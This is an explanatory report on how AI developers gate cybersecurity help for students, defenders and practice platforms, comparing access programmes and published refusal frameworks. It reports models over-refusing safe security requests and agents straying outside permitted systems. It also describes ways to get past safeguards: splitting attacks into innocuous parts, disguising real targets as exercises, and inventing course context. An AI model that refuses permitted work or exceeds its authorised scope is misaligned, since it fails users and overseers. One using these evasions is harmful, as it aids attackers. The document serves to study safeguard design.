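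The lecturer would face a different uncertainty at OpenAI, which restricts Daybreak to internal use and doesn't say whether enrolled students are internal users. Anthropic's distinction between an organisation's own work and work for customers leaves the same gap, since students are neither staff nor ordinary customers. In *Request Daybreak Access*, an application form for organisations, OpenAI asks for "professional use-case information". Elsewhere, it says that it also considers an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and a lecturer could fairly argue that training future defenders does that.

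Data retention is also a concern for the university, because by default Anthropic requires that people be able to review conversations its automated systems have flagged. A lecturer who made the tool compulsory would put students' mistakes and half-finished exploits into a monitored record, so they should probably offer an alternative to anyone who objects.

It is hard to tell from OpenAI's published figures how a university would fare. In April 2026, the company aimed to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), thousands of defenders were using Daybreak across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. The announcement doesn't count universities separately or give the number of applications needed to calculate an approval rate. In it, OpenAI also commits $1 billion to subsidised access,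 training and support, with priority for water and electricity providers, local government, small banks, non-profits and similar defenders. A non-profit university might qualify for help protecting its own network, but that is a different purpose from teaching a class.

### The practice platform

A company that hosts hacking exercises has good reason to want an AI tutor that doesn't refuse to help with the company's puzzles, but it can't build one with Anthropic's relaxed safeguards yet. Anthropic calls any product in which customers can prompt the model an "unconstrained product", and it isn't yet accepting applications for those. Offering one without approval breaks the programme's terms and can lead to removal from the programme.

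Anthropic recently began accepting applications for "constrained" products for defensive work, in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. The practice company might build a tool that tests a learner's malware detection rule and returns a standard report. It could also apply to run a managed service, in which its staff use Claude and review the feedback before sending it to learners. Either could be useful, but neither would replace a tutor, because learners couldn't ask follow-up questions.

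The company's own staff have better prospects. They could use approved access to build and test exercises, which are the company's own products. If the company counts as a security firm, its proof for Red Team Access could be one recent public credit, in its own name, for discovering a software flaw.

There may also be a way around the restriction on products. Anthropic lets users of third-party apps that support the programme apply for verification themselves through a link from the app. It gives coding tools as an example of such apps and doesn't say whether a practice platform could become one. If it could, adult learners might be able to use a chat tutor with Defense Access. But each learner would have to go through the identity check, which is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to try a few puzzles.

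OpenAI bans the use of Daybreak for customers or other outside users. It directs companies that serve customers to a separate partner programme, where OpenAI considers limited product features with "curated outputs" and services run by the partner's trained staff. OpenAI wrote in April that access to its more permissive models may come with limits because it may know less about the user, the setting and the purpose when requests come through another company's platform.

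That concern is fair for resellers in general, but a practice platform is unusual because it owns the targets and knows which exercise each learner has open. It could give a developer better evidence that an attack is authorised than a passport could, but neither company's rules describe a way to submit it.

### Researchers who lost access in August 2026

Approved users can also lose access. Around 19 August 2026, users on OpenAI's community forum began reporting that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared without warning. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user reported losing it a day after getting it. Several said they had been approved and had used it normally, but now saw a page inviting them to start verification again.

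A reply in OpenAI's name blamed a "technical issue" affecting a limited set of users and asked them to verify again. OpenAI added, "This was our error", on a help page from the same week. It didn't say how many people had lost access, and it warned that reapplying did not guarantee they would get it back.

Some users in the thread wrote that the new checks failed, and two reported that the system stopped letting them try after three attempts. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had been approved for more than a month said they were judged ineligible when they reapplied. Support staff said they couldn't restore the old approval or change the new result. At the time, OpenAI offered no retries or appeals. It now lets applicants try again if the system offers another attempt, but still doesn't allow support staff to overrule a decision.

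It isn't clear what went wrong. OpenAI wrote that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts, which sounds as if the system had approved people it should have rejected. If so, some of those who failed the second check may never have met the requirements. Others may have been wrongly rejected. It's impossible to tell from a forum thread how many people verified again without trouble.

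Either way, a student partway through a course would have gone back to standard safeguards without notice. OpenAI's explanation concerned individual accounts, so a class approved through its university might not have been affected.

### What an identity check can show

The main reason to check people as well as requests, given in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), is that defenders and attackers can send the same words. Passing an identity check takes more effort than claiming authorisation, and it gives the developer someone to hold responsible if the account is misused. For example, the blogger AppSec Santa hit a block in Claude one morning, applied under a real name and had Anthropic's approval that afternoon.

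But knowing who someone is doesn't show what they are attacking. A verified student could paste in a program stolen from a company and call it homework, and the model would be no better able to tell. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks won't prevent all misuse, and combines them with other safeguards. Anthropic warns approved members that they may still run into refusals and blocks on work that their tier allows.

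OpenAI's stated principles are more generous than its current rules. When it widened the programme in April, Fouad Matin told reporters, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and wrote that it didn't think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. The current rules judge applicants on their ability to strengthen the security ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with those principles and will probably put beginners at a disadvantage.

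Users have objected mostly to how verification works in practice. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another forum thread, one user complained that a broken process was locking out the researchers it was meant to support. Users also need verification more than OpenAI once expected. Early in 2026, OpenAI wanted "very few users" to have to join, but by August many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's newer models have since made Blue less useful to individuals, who can't apply for a higher level of access.

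Much of the evidence both companies accept is the kind an employer produces, such as business registrations, security certificates and client references. A student could offer proof of enrolment, a public course page or a contest registration. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently. A course page on a university's website would meet that standard, but the programme's lists of proofs include no equivalent.

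Strict conditions make sense for Red Team Access because the strongest models can now take over a well-protected practice network unaided. They are much harder to justify for a beginner who wants help with a textbook exploit, since that student would have to show a passport to get help that is available from a downloadable model without an identity check.

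## Published proposals for telling a lesson from an attack

Verified access depends on who is asking. Researchers have also proposed judging the request itself, the target, or how much an answer would help an attacker. Nearly all of these researchers had professional defenders in mind, so the effect on students must mostly be inferred.

### Irregular's five properties

The most detailed proposal comes from Irregular, the company that tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sets out five properties for rating a cybersecurity request. The UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the work.

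| Property | What it rates | Levels, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | How much harm to expect if the user is hostile | Negligible or none; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer contains | Non-expert; apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience); practitioner (3–10 years); expert (10 years or more) |
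| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the defences of the user or their organisation | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often legitimate users make such requests | Extremely rare or no legitimate use; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

Linder and colleagues illustrate how much a model can contribute to an attack by expanding one request in steps. Checking private code for syntax errors contributes nothing, and searching it for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing exploits for those flaws is a meaningful contribution. If the model must then find vulnerable targets online and attack them, it automates nearly the whole attack.

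Contribution and complexity estimate how much an answer raises an attacker's chance of success, and risk estimates the damage if the attack succeeds. Benefit and frequency estimate the value to defenders. Complexity can also be a reason to answer, because an expert-level answer is worth more to a defender who has no expert to ask. The framework's best argument for answering beginners' questions is that a simple answer gives an attacker little that a web search wouldn't.

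Cybersecurity and AI safety experts developed the properties by trial and error. They wrote requests that they considered harmless, dual-use or malicious, and rated them on an initial set of properties. Then they looked for pairs with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might still treat differently. When they found such a pair, they redefined a property or added one, and they stopped when they could find no obvious counterexample. Linder and colleagues present the result as organised expert judgement, not as objective measurement.

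Three established models of cyberattacks put two nearly identical requests in the same category. Both are for instructions on making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Irregular's experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more complex and less common among legitimate users, so a policy based on these properties could refuse it and allow the Windows one.

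### Why stated intent doesn't count

The framework leaves out the user's stated purpose. Linder and colleagues argue that attackers can hide their intentions and that nobody can reliably infer them from a request. They also found that current models give the stated purpose too much weight. Three leading models refused to collect password files from cloud storage and erase the logs when the request had an openly malicious introduction. They complied with the same request without the introduction.

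Under such a policy, mentioning a course or contest would no longer help a student, but it also couldn't hurt, as it may have in the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied. The drawback is that the policy would ignore openly malicious purposes, which are good evidence when people state them. Anthropic prohibits requests with such purposes even from verified users.

Linder and colleagues still consider intent indirectly, by treating a request they expect to be rare as a weak sign of malice. They acknowledge that many legitimate requests are rare too. People with unusual hobbies would be most disadvantaged by this.

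### From ratings to a refusal

A decision tree turns the ratings into a decision by checking one property at a time. Linder and colleagues give three example policies without recommending any of them. The strictest uses only two properties:

1. If the offensive risk is above low, refuse.
2. If the defensive benefit is below moderate, refuse. Otherwise, comply.

(The paper is inconsistent about the second step. Its table of outcomes has this policy refusing a request with low risk and moderate benefit, so the real cut-off may be "significant".)

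Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this policy would block many useful requests. For example, it would block a request to review an organisation's internet address settings and suggest safer ones, because the experts rated the risk as medium.

The other two policies use all five properties. For a request with a meaningful contribution, medium risk, apprentice-level complexity and significant benefit, the middle policy is to comply if such requests are quite common among legitimate users and to refuse if they are quite uncommon. The most permissive policy is to comply in both cases. All three require refusing an expert-level request with a meaningful contribution, high risk, negligible benefit and few legitimate users.

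### Four requests rated

The author, not Irregular, assigned the ratings below, and another rater could reasonably move several by a level. In the last two rows, the strict policy's decision follows from its wording, and the middle policy's decision is an estimate based on the closest published outcome.

| | Core War warrior | Explanation of a flaw in a practice program | Report on a malware sample | Scan of live systems |
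|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | None | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Offensive risk | Negligible | Low | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Non-expert | Apprentice | Practitioner | Apprentice |
| Defensive benefit | Negligible | Negligible | Moderate | Significant |
| Expected frequency | Extremely rare | Occasional | Quite common | Extremely common |
| Strict policy | Refuse | Refuse | Comply, if moderate benefit is enough | Refuse |
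| Middle policy | No close match | No close match | Probably comply | Probably comply |

The two safest requests are for a programming-game warrior and for help finding the flaw a teacher deliberately put in a program. The strict policy refuses both because they have no defensive benefit. The student may learn a great deal from the explanation, but none of the properties measures learning. Defensive benefit covers only the security of the user or their organisation, and the frequency levels describe what defenders do.

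Oddly, if the same flaw were in software that a company relied on, explaining it would have at least a moderate benefit, so the request would be more likely to get through even though the answer could do more harm. The scan is the only one of the four requests that touches working systems, yet the middle policy would probably allow it. The ratings also don't depend on whether the user has permission to scan those systems.

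The Core War player's request might never reach the decision tree, because Linder and colleagues designed the framework for cybersecurity requests and a company would presumably filter out all others first. Applied literally to every request, the strict policy would refuse even to convert image files, which they also rate as having negligible defensive benefit. But Core War's vocabulary could easily get a request classed as security work. If the tree checked contribution first, it could approve the warrior immediately, but the decision on explaining the flaw would still depend on that request's other ratings.

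Linder and colleagues suggest several further properties, but educational value is not among them. One is the gap between what the user can already do and the expertise in the answer. This gap is largest for beginners, so a policy that counted it only as a risk would penalise the people with the most to learn.

### Raters who disagree and attacks in small parts

Linder and colleagues rated requests by hand and offer no automatic method, so a company would have to build a classifier, perhaps by training it on expert ratings. The experts sometimes disagreed, for instance on whether extracting data from a certain Windows password file takes an apprentice or a practitioner. Ratings of expected frequency were especially subjective because they depended on where each expert had worked, and Linder and colleagues recommend using real data for them.

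Security experts can disagree about how dangerous a request is, even with detailed instructions. In *CyberDualEval*, a benchmark of dual-use requests (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), three experts rated 430 requests on a single four-level scale of how close a correct answer would come to a usable attack. Any two of them chose the same level 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether a request was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. Irregular's framework requires five such ratings, although not every disagreement would change the decision.

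The framework also rates each request on its own, so an attacker can split an attack into parts that each look harmless. According to Linder and colleagues, this happened in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. They conclude that companies also need checks that work across requests. Such checks could easily flag students too, because a good course also teaches an attack in small steps, from how a flaw arises to an exploit.

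### Other published options

Several other proposals could supplement or replace ratings of this kind. Each suits some settings better than others, and each is open to abuse:

| Option | Setting it helps most | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the target | Web puzzles that an agent can reach | Make a real system look like an exercise |
| Using context and conversation history | Long exercises with several steps | Invent a course and act the part |
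| Allowing explanation only | Finding and understanding flaws | Build the exploit from the explanation |
| Partial answers | Textbook questions and hints | Get the missing parts elsewhere |
| Verified access | Malware and reverse engineering courses for adults | Misuse or share an approved account |
| Measuring uplift against weaker models | Beginners' exercises | Use a well-known exploit on unpatched systems |
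| Signed permission | Contests and practice networks | Sign for systems that belong to someone else |

### Checking the target

Jones and colleagues propose that an agent inspect a target before deciding whether to attack it. It would look at the server's responses, security certificate and pages, and weigh these together with what the user says. They sort targets into three groups:

- Red: government, health care, power grids and transport. The agent always refuses.
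- Green: obvious exercises, such as capture-the-flag web servers and dummy targets on the user's own machine. The agent always helps.
- Yellow: everything else, which includes most security work. The decision depends on context.

The green group is the closest thing to a published rule for education. It would help with web puzzles, the only kind of security work Jones and colleagues cover. But a student who pastes part of a compiled program into a chat gives the model no target to inspect.

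Current models rarely behave as the proposal requires. In 800 runs against realistic copies of public websites with flaws added, agents inspected the target and then refused only 18 times. When asked to plan a security assessment of unmodified public websites, the models identified the sites as real in 44% to 98% of cases, but six of the eight never refused.

The main weakness is that a real target can be disguised as a test. When the researchers made real websites look like local test servers, no model recognised them as real more than 15% of the time. Gemini models went on to look for a flag after finding a flaw, even on sites that were supposed to be real, apparently because their training included so many capture-the-flag contests.

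### Context and conversation history

Saebo and colleagues tested whether a description of the user's situation changes a model's decisions. They added four different introductions, one about a graduate course assignment, to 50 of their tasks and tried five models. Ideally, a model given an introduction would help with more of the safe requests and no more of the risky ones.

An introduction describing the setting didn't clearly improve the responses of any of the five models, and three hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with 53.4% of the safe requests without an introduction and between 37.0% and 50.7% with one. The subset had 73 safe requests and each model tried each one once, so the decline ranges from two requests to twelve, and a decline of two could easily be chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky requests when given an introduction. On this evidence, describing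 the setting doesn't help students who use a strict model and may help attackers who use a lenient one.

Conversation history takes more effort to fake than an introduction. In a second small test, GPT-5.6 Terra did the 50 tasks with its own earlier work carried over from one stage to the next. Total refusals fell from 44 to 41. Blocks by OpenAI's filter fell from 43 to 35, but the model's own refusals rose from one to six. These differences may also be chance, and the history contained only the model's work on the same flaw. Nobody has yet tested whether a syllabus or a term's worth of exercises would help a model recognise a student.

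### Allowing explanation but not exploitation

CyberDualEval divides each of its 430 tasks into three requests: find and explain a flaw, demonstrate it, and build an exploit that an attacker could use. Saebo and colleagues count every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Using expert ratings, they classify 157 of the demonstrations as safe and 273 as risky.

A simple rule that allows explanations and refuses everything else would refuse all 703 risky requests and allow 430 of the 587 safe ones. None of the ten models tested matched that overall score. GPT-6 Astra came closest because it almost followed the rule, refusing every demonstration and exploit but only five explanations. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused every demonstration and exploit, and its published rate implies that it refused nearly half of the explanations too. (Saebo and colleagues counted a fallback to a weaker model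 as a refusal.)

The rule also blocks the 157 safe demonstrations, such as an input that crashes a program without giving anyone control of it. Beginners often need one to see that a flaw is real. A follow-up test suggests that the mildest demonstrations provide little help in building an exploit. Two downloadable models tried to build exploits with and without a working demonstration. Neither succeeded on nine flaws with the lowest-rated demonstrations. On the 27 flaws with the highest-rated ones, a demonstration raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 and MiMo V2.6 Pro's from 21 to 26.

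CyberDualEval provides only indirect evidence about teaching. Just 14 of its tasks come from capture-the-flag contests. Its scoring also counts refusing a player's request for an exploit as correct, so a model with a perfect score would be little help with exploitation puzzles.

Linder and colleagues suggest drawing the line between assisting and executing instead. A model could provide guidance or code but not carry out the action itself. That would suit an exploitation course better, because students could get help with an exploit and run it on the practice target themselves. Attackers could run it too, but they would have to do more of the work. The RAND trials support this only weakly, because the agent that did much better than people with chatbots also used newer models.

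### Partial answers

A model can also give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this, using a method described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The training penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including those that help indirectly by suggesting a safer alternative. OpenAI found that GPT-5 was more helpful than its earlier o3 model and safer on dual-use requests.

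This should suit students, who generally learn more from an explanation than from a finished solution. But models don't always identify the safe part correctly. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark that varies the intent behind a request while keeping the task the same, found that models sometimes gave unsafe answers in abstract terms or changed their behaviour when a request was slightly reworded.

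Training of this kind faces a more basic obstacle with security questions, because it changes how the model answers, while most refusals now come from separate filters. Saebo and colleagues recorded 5,614 refusals for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, of which 5,586 came from filters and fallbacks. Almost all of GPT-6 Astra's refusals were immediate, so the model had no chance to write a partial answer.

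### Verified access and uplift

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues for giving different defenders different levels of access. In its sample scheme, makers of operating systems and security products get models with minimal safeguards, because an attack on them could affect many people and they are better able to keep their access secure. Other trusted organisations get partial access. Everyone else, which would include students, gets the version with safeguards.

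OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states a similar principle, that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that GPT-5.4-Cyber refused legitimate security work less often than standard GPT-5.4 and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. These differences could considerably benefit a course on reverse engineering or malware. TestingCatalog, a site that covers new AI products, listed educators among the programme's intended users, but the current conditions do not provide for classes. There appears to be no published evidence on whether verified students misuse their access.

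Judging requests by uplift, meaning how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools, offers a way to help students without checking who they are. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for bypasses of its safeguards that starts with uplift. If the output provides none, the scoring stops and the bypass is classed as informational. The top score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, so help that is useful only to novices counts for less. Applied to ordinary requests, this approach would favour beginners' exercises and give less weight to the worry, raised after the first RAND trial, that basic help might encourage new attackers.

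The three downloadable models in CyberDualEval each refused at most ten of 1,290 requests, and succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. If another model refuses the same requests, it therefore does fairly little to stop an attacker, who can use a downloadable model instead. This conclusion doesn't extend to finding new flaws, because the benchmark uses existing flaws and puzzles.

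### Proposals made for teaching

There appears to be no published proposal for course accounts, or for practice platforms to vouch for a target. The closest technical design is for professional penetration testers. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes that an agent act only under a signed permission naming the client, the operator and the systems they may attack. Before each action, the software around the model checks that:

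- the signature is genuine and the permission is for this copy of the software;
- the permission is still valid and isn't a replay of an old one;
- both the target and the action are within the permission and the software's own settings.

Nothing the agent reads or concludes while working can widen the permission. To pass the proposal's tests, the software must also block redirects to systems outside the permission and reject expired or altered permissions.

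Like the client, contest organisers control the targets and decide who may attack them. A signed list of targets could keep agents from straying outside the permitted systems, as they often did in the trial by Yu and colleagues. The list wouldn't by itself prevent refusals, because the AI developer's classifier is separate from the software that checks the permission. To prevent them, the developer would have to accept the organiser's signature as evidence and have a way to check that the organiser controls the targets.
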